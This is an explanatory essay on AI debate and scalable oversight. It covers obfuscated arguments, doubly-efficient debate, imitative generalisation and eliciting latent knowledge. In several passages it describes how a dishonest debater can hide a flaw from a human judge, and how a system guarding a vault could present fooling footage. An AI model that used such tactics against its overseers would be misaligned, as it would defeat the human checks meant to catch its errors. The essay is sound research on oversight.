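If Alice tries to prove that RSA-2048 is prime by ruling out every divisor, she has to write more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines and can't finish. If she instead writes a false record of a fast primality test, Bob can repeat each squaring and point to the first wrong line. Every claim in the transcript is written out in full, so Bob never has to go through it more than once to find a flaw.

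For a computation of *T* steps, the honest side only has to do work proportional to *T* log *T*. If *T* is a million, that is some constant multiple of 20 million steps. The number of questions put to people doesn't grow with *T*. The honest side's guarantee also holds against an opponent with unlimited computing power, which formalizes the hope that lying should be harder than refuting a lie.

The first protocol assumes that human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question. People disagree, so the paper has a second protocol in which Alice predicts probabilities. Its example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions tell Alice to find the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure exam results after at least six weeks, and then analyse the results statistically. Suppose Alice leaves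 out one study, predicting a 3/4 chance that a person would see a clear flaw in it, and Bob objects. The judge sends the study to human raters. Alice wins if close to three-quarters of them see a clear flaw, and Bob wins otherwise.

The theorem for the second protocol assumes that if no human answer's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of the conclusion shifts by no more than *K* points. It needs this assumption because small errors in the predicted probabilities can add up over a long computation. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². For an argument that needs all of its thousand uncertain steps, *K* can be about a thousand, and the protocol no longer saves human judgements. The published constants are also so large that even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. The proof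 was meant to show that this number doesn't depend on *T*, and presumably nobody would run the protocol with those constants, but "a constant number of queries" can still be very large.

The more serious burden falls on the debaters, because Alice must be able to produce the full human-checkable argument. In their later paper on obfuscation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that an AI system that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

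If Alice's only argument for the refund program is to go through ten billion combinations of discount, currency and delivery date, then at a thousand lines a second she would need almost four months to write the transcript for a single training example. If she can find a general proof that covers all the combinations, she might need a few pages. So the usefulness of doubly-efficient debate depends on how often true and important claims have complete and reasonably short arguments.

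Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their theorems cover computations that a person could verify by reading the entire transcript, given enough time. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question, which may overestimate AI systems. They end by asking for an intermediate model, in which the honest side has an efficient strategy even though no transcript of manageable length exists. Prover-estimator debate is one attempt at such a model.

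### How much the judge reads, and whether an opponent is needed

Two results from 2026 help show which part of this takes so much computation. First, *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, also proves that the logarithmic number of bits the judge has to read can't be reduced by much. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge pick at random what to read can save no more than about three of them.

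The judge's reading time is close to the minimum possible, and it was never the reason obfuscated arguments worked. The paper leaves open whether the logarithmic figure still holds when Bob's computing power is limited.

The other result removes Bob. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and that developers may not be able to count on either condition. They ask whether a single system could prove its answer to a much weaker judge. Complexity theorists have had proofs of this kind for decades, but only for computations with an exact mathematical definition, which human judgement lacks. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that no single-prover method can handle every computation that consults an oracle. If the conclusion depends on each of a million human answers being right, the judge has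 to check them all, because nobody is there to point to the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues therefore restrict the computations. Their main case is a robust computation, whose output stays the same when a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The system supplies its list of questions and answers, and the judge spot-checks it. Later questions may depend on earlier answers, so a dishonest system could adjust its list to suit the checks. To prevent this, one version of the protocol makes the system send short checksums of the list at the start. In the version that needs the fewest questions, the judge asks the oracle a number proportional to 1/ε, which for ε = 1% is some multiple of a hundred, however long the computation is. This version is secure only against a dishonest system with limited computing power. A separate protocol needs just one question, but it works only when the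 oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a strong mathematical structure that nobody should expect human judgement to have.

Chen and colleagues think it is natural to assume robustness when the oracle is a person, since people make mistakes. Where robustness is missing, they suggest adding it by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer from several people. I doubt this would help much.

Suppose an argument holds only if all of its thousand steps hold, and 101 people judge each step by majority vote. Changing 51 of the 101,000 answers, or 0.05%, is enough to overturn the conclusion if all 51 are about the same step. Asking more people makes each step more reliable but never makes the argument robust in the sense the theorem requires.

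A judge can verify arguments that hold despite scattered errors even without an opponent. Adding an opponent lets the judge also verify fragile arguments, as long as somebody can write them out in full. Neither method works for an argument that is both fragile and too long to write out, like the one Alice used for RSA-2048.

### Is factoring too artificial?

Barnes and Christiano don't think their factoring example would cause trouble in a real debate. Alice's search through a vast range looks nothing like Bob's short proof that the fast test works, so a judge could learn to distrust arguments like hers. They think practical cases are harder to tell apart, and point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

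Bob may be able to expose Alice without relying on the judge's suspicion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay about doubly-efficient debate and its limits, proposes that Bob multiply two large primes he has chosen and give the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If she claims to know which intervals contain no factor, Bob can expose her because he knows the factors. The essay calls such a question a trapdoor instance, meaning one that Bob can answer only because he built it.

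The idea has two weaknesses. First, some hard problems have no known way to build trapdoor instances that look like real ones, and the essay gives an example based on hash functions. Second, Alice can say "I don't know" about Bob's number. As a reply below the essay concedes, that counts against her only if the two problems are known to be about equally hard, and nobody had a workable way to formalise this.

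A reader of the essay more broadly questioned how often obfuscated arguments occur. Such an argument has to spread the chance of error thinly over many leaves. This is easy with primes, but it may be difficult in other subjects, and people may be able to tell that it is.

The reply distinguished mild obfuscation, which is probably common, from cases like factoring. When asked for the best flight, drug candidate or chess move, Alice can offer the best she has found while suspecting that more work would turn up something better. Bob can usually beat her by working longer, and an overseer can look for this by giving one side more computing time and checking whether the answer changes. In factoring, by contrast, a partial search gives Bob almost nothing. It is an open question whether gaps that wide occur in ordinary subjects or only in problems with special structure that a protocol could exploit.

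The factoring example is enough to prove that shared concepts don't guarantee that a flaw can be found, but it doesn't show how often the flaw in an everyday argument is too hard to find.

### Looking for costly flaws in ordinary questions

An early mathematical model by Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, gives some idea of what to measure. It represents the world as a long list of features, all known to the debaters. Each statement truthfully reveals one feature. The judge hears at most *N* statements from each side and updates a probability after each one. If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the honest debater can reveal them all and debate finds the truth. If it depends on even one more, the result can be as wrong as possible.

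Some of the hard questions are unfair to one debater. For example, the honest debater may need fifty statements to show that a program is safe in fifty currencies, while the dishonest debater only has to avoid helping.

Others involve evidence that is quick to state and slow to rebut. Kovařík and Carey build these by adding an unlikely problem to a question, together with an equally unlikely fix. Neither affects the judge's estimate until someone mentions it. When the dishonest debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix has five parts, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one statement, so twenty turns are enough to answer only four such complaints. For the refund program, the complaint might be that the payment company once had a bug in partial refunds. Answering it could mean establishing which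 version the shop uses, when the company fixed the bug, and what the tests cover.

This problem is related to obfuscation but differs from it, because the honest debater in the model always knows the rebuttal and the only limit is the judge's patience. Debaters in the model also can't make high-level claims and break them into parts, so they can't build obfuscated arguments. Kovařík and Carey regard such claims as critical to the success of debate and suggest adding them to future models.

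The model also gives a reason for optimism about many everyday questions. When the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as they roughly are when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car, their strengths add up, so a single hidden flaw can't overturn the conclusion. Each side does best by giving its strongest points, the order of speaking doesn't matter, and the judge's error depends only on the evidence that nobody had time to mention.

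For other questions, Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the order in which the debaters speak, as an easy way to detect a possible problem. If changing who speaks last can move the judge's final estimate from 30% to 70%, then at least one answer that a debater could give without losing because of it is 20 points or more from the truth.

A similar test for hidden flaws would measure search effort. Researchers could take questions with known answers from medicine, law, software and engineering, have skilled debaters write dishonest arguments of increasing size, and record how long equally trained honest opponents take to find a flaw. In some trials, the honest side should get ten or a hundred times as much computation, to separate the mild cases from those like factoring. If the effort grows with the number of levels in the argument, honest debaters are steering towards the flaw, and debate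 can work much as its inventors hoped. If it grows with the number of leaves, they are searching blindly, and ordinary disputes resemble the factoring example. The 2020 physics trees suggest blind searching, but Barnes and Christiano recorded no search times and didn't vary the size of the arguments, so their results don't show which pattern is typical.

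## The conceptual explanation: knowledge with no argument people can check

More computing time will expose some flaws, but it may not help an honest debater whose knowledge never took the form of an argument. Barnes and Christiano hypothesise that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is to reason step by step, as people do in logic or arithmetic. The other is to learn from many examples and generalise, as a mechanic does in learning to hear when a wheel bearing is worn. The mechanic may have no steps of reasoning for a debate to check.

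A mechanic who has listened to thousands of cars may be right to feel 90% sure that a noise comes from a bearing. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in that much confidence far more often than they can write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check at every step. Experts have concepts that shorten their reasoning, but an argument for a layperson can't use them. Experts may also trust a concept because it has worked well for them, even if they can't derive it from anything simpler.

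This matters for AI systems because a system may recommend a plan because of consequences that its overseers can't see. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagines a model that predicts what a person, Alice, will say next. The model may represent her thoughts in detail, because this helps it predict her words, and yet be unable to answer "What is Alice thinking?" Developers can train a model to give answers that they can check themselves, such as predictions of Alice's words. The simplest model that gives those answers may also happen to give some that they can't check. Christiano calls information inaccessible if developers can't get it in either of these ways.

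The distinction also applies to debate. Anyone can see whether an argument convinces the judge, but whether it is correct may be inaccessible, so training can reward debaters only for winning the judge's verdict.

### Three things "no argument" can mean

People who say that a machine's knowledge can't be explained may be making any of three claims:

- (a) Nobody can state the content in human terms at all.
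- (b) People can state the content, but only at enormous length.
- (c) People can state the content easily, but the grounds for believing it are a track record and not an argument.

The mechanic's knowledge is of type (c), and so is a programmer's feeling that some code will be hard to maintain. Everyone understands the claim, but a programmer asked for reasons may have little to offer beyond many intuitions that have usually turned out right.

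In the interview with Filan, Barnes described how an ordinary debate would have to handle such a claim. One debater states how often a rule of thumb worked on each half of the training examples, and the opponent contests whichever figure is false. As in the debate about counting primes, the opponent can't tell which figure to contest, because a system that learns efficiently keeps the rule but not the record of how often it worked.

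The difficulty seems manageable when somebody can state the rule. If the debaters disagree about whether the rule was right 90% or 80% of the time, checking a few hundred random examples from the stored data would nearly always settle it. The judge wouldn't need to find one particular error, because a bad record contains many. But an intuition is rarely a single rule. It may combine thousands of faint patterns, and the debater may be unable to say which past cases are relevant. Even a good record is weak evidence about cases unlike those in it.

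For (b), *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) gives the example of a blind person who has to label photographs using only written instructions. The instructions would have to explain how to go through an image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. Each step would be easy to state and check, but there would be too many for anyone to carry out. A small photograph, 224 pixels on each side, has about 50,000 pixels, and the simplest sort of edge detector does nine multiplications per pixel, or about 450,000 in total. At five seconds each, these would take 26 days without a break, and the person would still have to work out from the map of edges what the photograph shows.

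Examples of (a) are harder to give, because describing one in words partly shows that words can express it. The nearest candidate is in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which notes that researchers who look inside a large language model recognise some of its computations but fail to recognise many others. The unrecognised computations might use human concepts that nobody has located yet, or some of them might work in alien ways that have no short explanation.

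"No short explanation" is still a claim about length. Christiano and colleagues admit that they can't say precisely why a translation from a machine's concepts into human ones should exist. This leaves (a) open, but they don't argue for it. Barnes and Christiano rely on (b), that an argument without the expert's concepts is long, and (c), that the expert's trust in those concepts comes from experience. So the case for the conceptual explanation doesn't depend on thoughts that humans could never have.

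### Davidson against untranslatable schemes

A well-known argument in Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) suggests that the most sweeping form of (a) makes no sense. Davidson was responding to writers who held that different cultures, or scientists before and after a revolution in their field, live in different conceptual worlds. He associated conceptual schemes with languages, so two schemes would be wholly different only if no significant range of sentences in one language could be translated into the other.

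Davidson asked what would justify calling something a conceptual scheme if nobody could translate it. One answer is that it organises the world. But to organise anything, a language has to pick out separate things and group them, and a language that does this already has a lot in common with ours. Another answer is that the scheme fits the evidence. Davidson held that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory, so the scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable.

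He thought that nobody could make sense of this combination. Following the logician Alfred Tarski, he held that we understand truth for a language through sentences such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white". Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Without a translation, we cannot understand what it would mean for the alien sentences to be true.

Davidson also considered languages that can be translated only in part. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome "yawl", he may have misjudged where the mast is, or he may use the word differently. We decide by assuming that most of what he believes is true, since otherwise we couldn't work out what any of his words mean. Even with that assumption, Davidson saw no sharp line between having different concepts and having different opinions.

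The argument works quite well against the idea of an AI debater whose entire ontology we cannot understand. A system that can argue in English about refunds and icebergs, and that mostly says true things about them, shares many concepts with its judge. But a debate can go wrong over a single missing concept. Thomas Nagel made a related point against Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could talk with us about many things but could never understand Maxwell's equations. A philosopher among them who used Davidson's argument to conclude that nothing lay beyond their understanding would be wrong.

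The argument also doesn't apply to (b) or (c). A translation can exist even if it runs to a billion pages, and a mechanic's words can be clear even if the grounds for them are inaccessible. Davidson was writing about speakers, while some AI systems produce only numbers or video frames. A follower of Davidson might deny that these systems' internal variables are concepts or beliefs at all, but that wouldn't make the systems' predictions any easier to check.

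### How a mismatch of concepts hides a flaw

A concept helps a debater find a flaw if the concept applies to the pieces of the argument as well as to the whole. A chessboard puzzle shows how this works. If two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

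Suppose a dishonest debater says that the dominoes do fit, because the board divides into two regions and dominoes can cover each of them. An honest debater who knows about colouring counts the squares of each colour in both regions. The whole board has unequal numbers of the two colours, so at least one region must too, and the honest debater contests the claim about that region. After a few more rounds the dispute is about a region of perhaps four squares, and the judge can see that two dominoes won't cover it. The honest debater uses colouring only to choose which claims to contest, so the judge never has to hear about it.

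In the 2020 dispute about two water pipes, by contrast, Barnes's argument from energy applied to the whole apparatus, and she couldn't tell from it which claim about pressure was false. In terms of the conditions that Barnes and Christiano list, she had a concept that answered the original question quickly, but the argument about pressure was structured so differently that the concept didn't help her find the error.

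A missing concept may not have been the only obstacle in the pipes example. A patient physicist could presumably find the false claim by working out the pressure at every point, in which case the concept was only a shortcut around a long calculation. A mismatch of concepts and a long search can occur together.

Barnes and Christiano describe two ways such a mismatch can defeat the honest side. In one, every argument that people could follow is so long and awkward for the AI system that it might not notice an error. In the other, the argument suits the system's concepts well enough that it would notice an error, but it can't convince the judge of this. When it finds no error, it therefore can't show the judge that this is evidence the argument is sound.

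How much a failed search for a flaw should reassure the judge can depend heavily on how likely the debater was to find a real one. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument contains a flaw, and a capable debater then looks for one and finds nothing. If the debater would have found a real flaw 95% of the time, the chance that one exists falls to about 5%. If the debater would have found it only 5% of the time, the chance is still about 49%. An expert may know from long experience that the detection rate is closer to 95%, but this is knowledge of type (c), and the judge has to rely on the expert's word.

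One possible remedy is for overseers to measure the figure by planting errors in similar arguments and counting how many the debater catches. They could then show the judge the score, so the judge could see a track record that had been private. The score would mislead the judge if a dishonest debater's own errors were harder to notice than the planted ones, and a dishonest debater would try to hide them better.

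### Imitative generalisation

Barnes and Christiano concluded that overseers who want to use knowledge of this sort must either restrict debate to arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find, or learn to trust what a system has picked up from its data. Imitative generalisation, which Christiano first called "learning the prior", is a proposal for doing the second. What the system learns from the data goes into a set of background assumptions, people judge how plausible these are, and a model then applies them as people would.

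Barnes explains it with photographs of dogs. The people labelling the photographs know what dogs are but don't know the breeds, and they have no guidebook. They have a set of already labelled photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. In the new photographs they need to label, some huskies stand on grass. A neural network trained in the usual way may learn to label a picture "husky" when its lower half has many white pixels. This rule fits the labelled photographs well but fails on huskies standing on grass.

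Imitative generalisation uses people's sense of what is plausible to rule it out:

1. The procedure proposes a written guide *z*, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. People judge how plausible the guide is before they see any data. This is its prior probability.
3. People take the guide as given and judge how likely each label is for each photograph. Models learn to imitate these judgements and the earlier ones, since there are far too many for people to make.
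4. A search looks for the guide with the highest value of log *P*(*z*) + Σ log *P*(label | photograph, *z*), where the sum runs over the labelled photographs.
5. People label some of the new photographs with the help of the winning guide, and a model learns to imitate them on the rest.

The formula is the standard Bayesian rule for weighing a hypothesis against evidence. Suppose there are 100 photographs of huskies, and people using either the wolf guide or the snow guide give the right label a probability of 0.9 each time. The sums are then equal, so the guides' scores differ only by their priors. If people find the wolf guide a thousand times more plausible, its score is higher by the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9.

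But a better fit to the data can outweigh the prior. If the snow guide gave the right label a probability of 0.97, it would gain about 7.5 across the 100 photographs and win. So the method protects against bad rules that fit the data as well as the good ones do, but less reliably against bad rules that fit better.

In a debate, the guide would replace the fruitless exchange about whose experience to trust. Barnes told Filan that in the dispute over energy and forces, the debaters could look up in the guide when each approach works. The search would have gone through the data once, and all later debates could use the result.

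The main difficulty is deciding what the guide should be made of. A guide containing everything a vision model knows would be an extremely long text, and searching through long texts for the best one is much harder than training a neural network. Barnes hopes that debate or amplification could help people consult a text too long to read. But disputes about what a trillion-word guide implies may also be open to obfuscated arguments, so this hope partly depends on already having what the method was meant to provide.

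Vision is also a favourable case, because people already understand pictures. It is much less clear how to write instructions about protein folding. Barnes told Filan that writing out everything learned by AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, would be hopelessly inefficient, and that people using the text would have no idea what was going on.

A guide could instead be a neural network with notes attached. The notes might label neuron 327 as a detector of dogs' ears and the final neuron as a detector of huskies. People would then judge whether the notes and connections make sense together. If the supposed husky detector responded to snow and took no input from ears, tail or coat, they would reject it. A blind labeller could also use the network's ear detector without calculating edges by hand.

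The notes create a new risk that the best guide may amount to "trust whatever this network outputs". Such a guide would fit the data extremely well without explaining anything. With a million photographs, an average gain of only 0.0001 in log probability per photograph adds up to 100 points, so people would have to find the guide about 10⁴³ times less plausible than its rivals to reject it. People can't judge plausibility that precisely. Barnes saw that people would need to mark such guides down, but found it unclear how to represent knowledge so that a more open guide would win.

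Barnes called imitative generalisation more of a research proposal than an algorithm and told Filan in 2021 that she and Christiano had no version that seemed likely to work.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Later that year Christiano and colleagues asked whether the problem would remain even if imitative generalisation worked. Their report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded, uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

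Some of those sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look fine. To predict the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap somewhere. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the system to report it. The question "Is the diamond still in the room?" uses only words everyone understands, so people can understand the answer.

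The obvious approach is to add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions by drawing on the predictor's calculations. People train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened and hope that it goes on answering honestly in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training:

- A direct translator converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
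- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and says that.

The honest translator and the simulator give different answers only when the video would fool a person, and people can't label those cases reliably. Mistakes in the training data even favour the simulator. If people label 20 of 10,000 cases wrongly, an honest translator disagrees with those 20 labels, while a perfect simulator matches all 10,000.

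Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible world where it fails. In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, secretly tamper with it, and then label the result. An onlooker might miss the tampering, so a reporter that imitates onlookers would give wrong answers. The breaker responds by describing a reporter that reasons as well as anyone could using human concepts. This reporter would check for every camera hack people can think of, but it would still miss an attack that exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

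The builder then uses AI assistants, trained by methods such as debate, to teach people the missing science. The breaker grants, for the sake of argument, that debate works as well as anyone has hoped and that obfuscated arguments are not a problem. The plan can still fail, because ordinary training may find a useful pattern with far less compute than any process that produces an explanation. A model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take much more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape. Developers with a fixed budget would then have a predictor that uses patterns the assistants cannot explain to people.

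This matters for the conceptual explanation because it describes a failure that would remain even if the search problem were completely solved. But the breaker's point is also partly about resources. The breaker argues that people might not have the resources to work through the explanation, and doesn't claim that none exists. Some researchers argue that people could in principle reproduce any machine computation in small steps. If so, a missing concept would only make the explanation longer.

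The builder next proposes imitative generalisation, which searches directly for the changes to people's assumptions that would let them predict the video best. It could therefore in principle find whatever ordinary training finds. The breaker responds that there may be an ontology mismatch, in which the best assumptions don't include concepts such as diamonds, robbers or rooms. People who adopted those assumptions could predict every frame of the video and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

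Such a mismatch could take several forms. People might think in terms of solid objects while the machine tracks atoms, though Christiano and colleagues consider such a clean difference unlikely, and relatively easy to translate if it did occur. A machine might also forecast social change using principles that don't refer to individual people or what they want. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the machine's working parts don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise.

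They didn't think a mismatch was hopeless. Writing the program that runs our universe might take us tens of thousands of years, but if someone handed it to us, we might find the part that corresponds to a diamond within a few years, and the match might then be obvious. But they wanted a procedure that would recognise the right match for any machine, and they had none. They also looked at ways to make training prefer the translator over the simulator when both fit the data, and found that each might fail.

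This argument is about what could go wrong. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. That standard is sensible for a safety method that must work on systems much more capable than today's, but describing such a case doesn't show how often real systems have concepts that people lack.

### From translation to estimation

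In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding clearly why it was hard. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to try. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It then turned to how to formalise the habit of treating quantities as independent until there is a reason to think otherwise, a more mathematical question that it considered central to ELK.

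In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* narrowed the aim again, to understanding a neural network's outputs better than one could by running it on random inputs. If a network does something catastrophic on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1% chance of revealing it. The researchers want to estimate such rates from the network's internal workings, without waiting to see a failure.

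*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports that by mid-2026 the center had an algorithm that estimates the average output of a basic kind of network from its weights more efficiently than sampling does. The algorithm works on average over random weights, but trained networks have structure that random ones lack. The researcher writes that the center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use such structure.

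Mechanistic anomaly detection is the part of the agenda closest to the vault. It would flag cases where an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as a camera showing a diamond because someone had taped a photograph to the lens, rather than because a diamond is there. People would only need to know that the usual cause was missing, and wouldn't need to translate the machine's concepts. But according to the Alignment Research Center account, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside for now. Imitative generalisation isn't among the five ingredients the account lists.

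Estimating how often a system fails also requires a definition of failure. One of the five ingredients is a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, as better or worse. The researcher calls this function the most neglected part of the plan. It would have to distinguish making the world good from making the user think it is good, much as the reporter in the vault had to distinguish a diamond from a picture of one.

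## Whether missing concepts are only longer arguments

If people can redo any machine's reasoning in small steps of their own, a missing concept makes an argument longer but never impossible. Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving argued this in 2024 in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, in response to an objection to doubly-efficient debate. The method works only if a debater can write out a complete argument that people could check, and the objection is that some of what AI systems compute may not break down into steps a person can judge.

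Brown-Cohen and Irving's answer relies on the extended Church-Turing thesis. A Turing machine is a model of a simple computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Under the Church-Turing thesis, it can carry out any computation that anything else can. Under the extended thesis, if another device takes *n* steps, the Turing machine takes at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. They reason that human judgement and whatever the AI system does are both computations, so the human way of reaching a result can be at most polynomially slower than the AI system's.

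The thesis is a conjecture about the physical world, and quantum computers probably violate its original form. That hardly matters for current AI systems, which run on ordinary chips. A neural network computes its output through a long series of multiplications and additions, any one of which a person could do with a pencil. For these systems, at least, it is hard to argue that the computation cannot be broken into steps a human could do.

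Brown-Cohen and Irving concede a weaker form of the objection, because polynomial growth can still be enormous. If the power is 100, as in their example, ten machine steps could become 10¹⁰⁰ human steps. Much smaller powers can also make an argument impractically long. Suppose Alice's system reaches its conclusion in a million steps and can write a thousand lines a second. A human version as long as the square of that number, 10¹² lines, would take about 32 years to write, and one as long as the cube would take about 32 million years.

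In the essay's example, such a gap arises when a language model reaches an answer in a few steps by applying a learned rule of thumb, but a justification humans could check is about as long as the training data.

### Two oracles

What debate needs, then, is a way to use the short machine version as a guide to the long human one, so that nobody has to write all of it. Doubly-efficient debate has one oracle, which stands for human judgement. The 2024 model adds a second, which stands for the AI system's learned intuition. Either oracle can answer a question with yes, no or "I don't know", and the model makes three assumptions about them:

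- Whenever the AI oracle doesn't know an answer, the human oracle doesn't know it either.
- The AI oracle may know answers that the human oracle doesn't.
- A program that consults only the human oracle can work out any answer the AI oracle gives, in a number of steps that depends on the length of the question.

The extended Church-Turing thesis is the reason for making the last assumption.

Suppose the refund software has grown into a huge system, and Alice's case that it never overpays consists of a million intuitive judgements. One of them might be that a certain function stays safe when two customers ask for refunds at the same moment. Alice makes each judgement at a glance. A programmer could also settle any of them, but would need a million small steps each time, so the full human-checkable argument has 10¹² steps. The debate avoids most of them:

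1. Alice writes out her million judgements.
2. Bob, whose intuition is as good as hers, names one that he says is wrong.
3. Alice expands that judgement into a million steps that people can check.
4. Bob names a faulty step in the expansion.
5. The judge examines that step, putting at most one question to a person.

Alice writes two million lines, which takes her about 33 minutes instead of 32 years. More levels save more time. Each oracle's answers expand into questions for the oracle below it, with people at the bottom. With three levels of a million steps each, Alice writes three million lines instead of 10¹⁸.

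If this worked, the judge would never have to learn the machine's concepts. Bob would use them to decide where to look, as the honest debater used colouring in the chessboard puzzle, and the expansion would state the disputed point in terms the judge already understands.

But Alice can fill her argument with questions that even the AI oracle can't answer. She answers yes to all million of them, and one answer is wrong. Bob can't judge any of the answers by intuition, so he has to guess which one to contest. In 999,999 cases out of a million he picks a true claim, Alice expands it in a million steps, and it holds up. To be sure of catching her, he would have to see every claim expanded, which brings the total back to 10¹² steps.

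The factoring debate has the same form. No quick intuition can tell whether an interval contains a factor of RSA-2048, although enough long division would settle it. (The essay's definition is slightly stricter than this, since its expansion program copies the AI oracle's answers, "I don't know" included. Its account of the failure needs the looser reading, in which patient checking can settle what intuition can't.)

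So replacing a missing concept with a longer argument brings back the problem of searching long arguments.

### Problems with planted solutions

Brown-Cohen and Irving's proposed repair tests whether Alice can really answer the kind of question her argument depends on. Bob runs such a test when he gives a fresh copy of Alice the product of two primes that only he knows. In the general version, at each level of the debate, Bob can either contest a step as before or pose a related problem for which he has planted a solution. If the fresh copy can't answer it, Bob may continue the debate on the planted problem. If the copy can answer it, he has to go back and contest a step of the original argument.

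For this to work, Bob must be able to make the planted problems, and Alice must be unable to tell them from the problems that normally come up in the debate. In the refund example, he could take a similar function, insert a fault that appears only for one rare combination of orders, and ask whether the function is safe. Programmers already do something like this in mutation testing, to learn how many faults their tests would catch.

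Two almost identical puzzles show how easily the first requirement can fail. Both use a 256-bit hash function that nobody knows how to run backwards. In the first puzzle, Alice receives a random string *x* and must find a string *w* that hashes with *x* to all zeros. Bob can't plant a solution, because finding a *w* that works should take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts. In the second puzzle, Alice receives *x* and a target *y*, and must find a *w* that hashes with *x* to *y*. Bob can plant a solution to this one by picking *x* and *w* at random, hashing them together once, and announcing the result as the target, which looks as random as any other.

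The difference is that Bob may choose the target in the second puzzle. In practical subjects he only sometimes has this freedom. For example, he can insert a bug into a program, but he can't easily invent a drug candidate that looks like all the others and has a rare side effect known only to him.

Letting Bob reverse the question would give him more freedom, but an honest Alice might then lose even if she could answer every question in her own argument. Suppose the question is whether a road map has a route of at most 100 km between two towns that never passes the same junction twice. Bob draws a random map and a random route. If the route is short enough, he asks the usual question, and if it is too long, he asks whether a route of more than 100 km exists. He knows the answer in both cases. But finding short routes is easy, while finding long ones is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as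 every problem in NP, so Alice might fail the reversed question.

The second requirement is no easier to meet. As in the factoring example, nobody knows how to show that Bob's problem is about as hard as the original.

### What a checked calculation proves

The reduction also has a weakness unrelated to search. Suppose a network with 100 billion weights is given a recording of a car and outputs "worn wheel bearing". It performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce each word. Alice can write them all down, Bob can point to any mistake, and the judge can settle the dispute by multiplying two numbers. This is the kind of human-checkable argument that the extended Church-Turing thesis implies, but it shows only that the network outputs those words, not that the bearing is worn.

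Cryptographers can already prove, without an opponent, that a neural network computed its output correctly. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) list such proofs for systems ranging from image classifiers to large language models. They distinguish these from checks that also depend on something outside the calculation, such as a physician's opinion on whether an employee is fit to work at heights, or a laboratory test of a drug candidate. A proof can establish that a model rated a molecule as non-toxic, but someone still has to test the molecule to find out whether the rating is right.

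In the husky example, the judge could check every multiplication in a network that relies on snow and in one that relies on the dog's shape, find no mistake in either, and still have no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

Alice could add the network's record on earlier cars, but the judge would still have to decide whether this car resembles them in the ways that matter. A judge who lacks the concepts the network relies on may not know which resemblances to look for.

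The two-oracle model does not address this question. Its AI oracle never gives a wrong answer, because it says "I don't know" when it doesn't know the truth, so the model assumes that the machine's intuition can be trusted. The model also assumes that the expansion consists of human judgements that support the answer. The extended Church-Turing thesis guarantees only an expansion into simple operations, which is a much weaker guarantee.

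This distinction also resolves an apparent conflict between the 2024 essay and the original paper on doubly-efficient debate. In that paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested that very powerful AI systems might perform polynomial-time computations that have no human-verifiable transcript of polynomial length. The thesis rules this out if verifying means repeating the machine's operations, but not if it means confirming that the answer is true.

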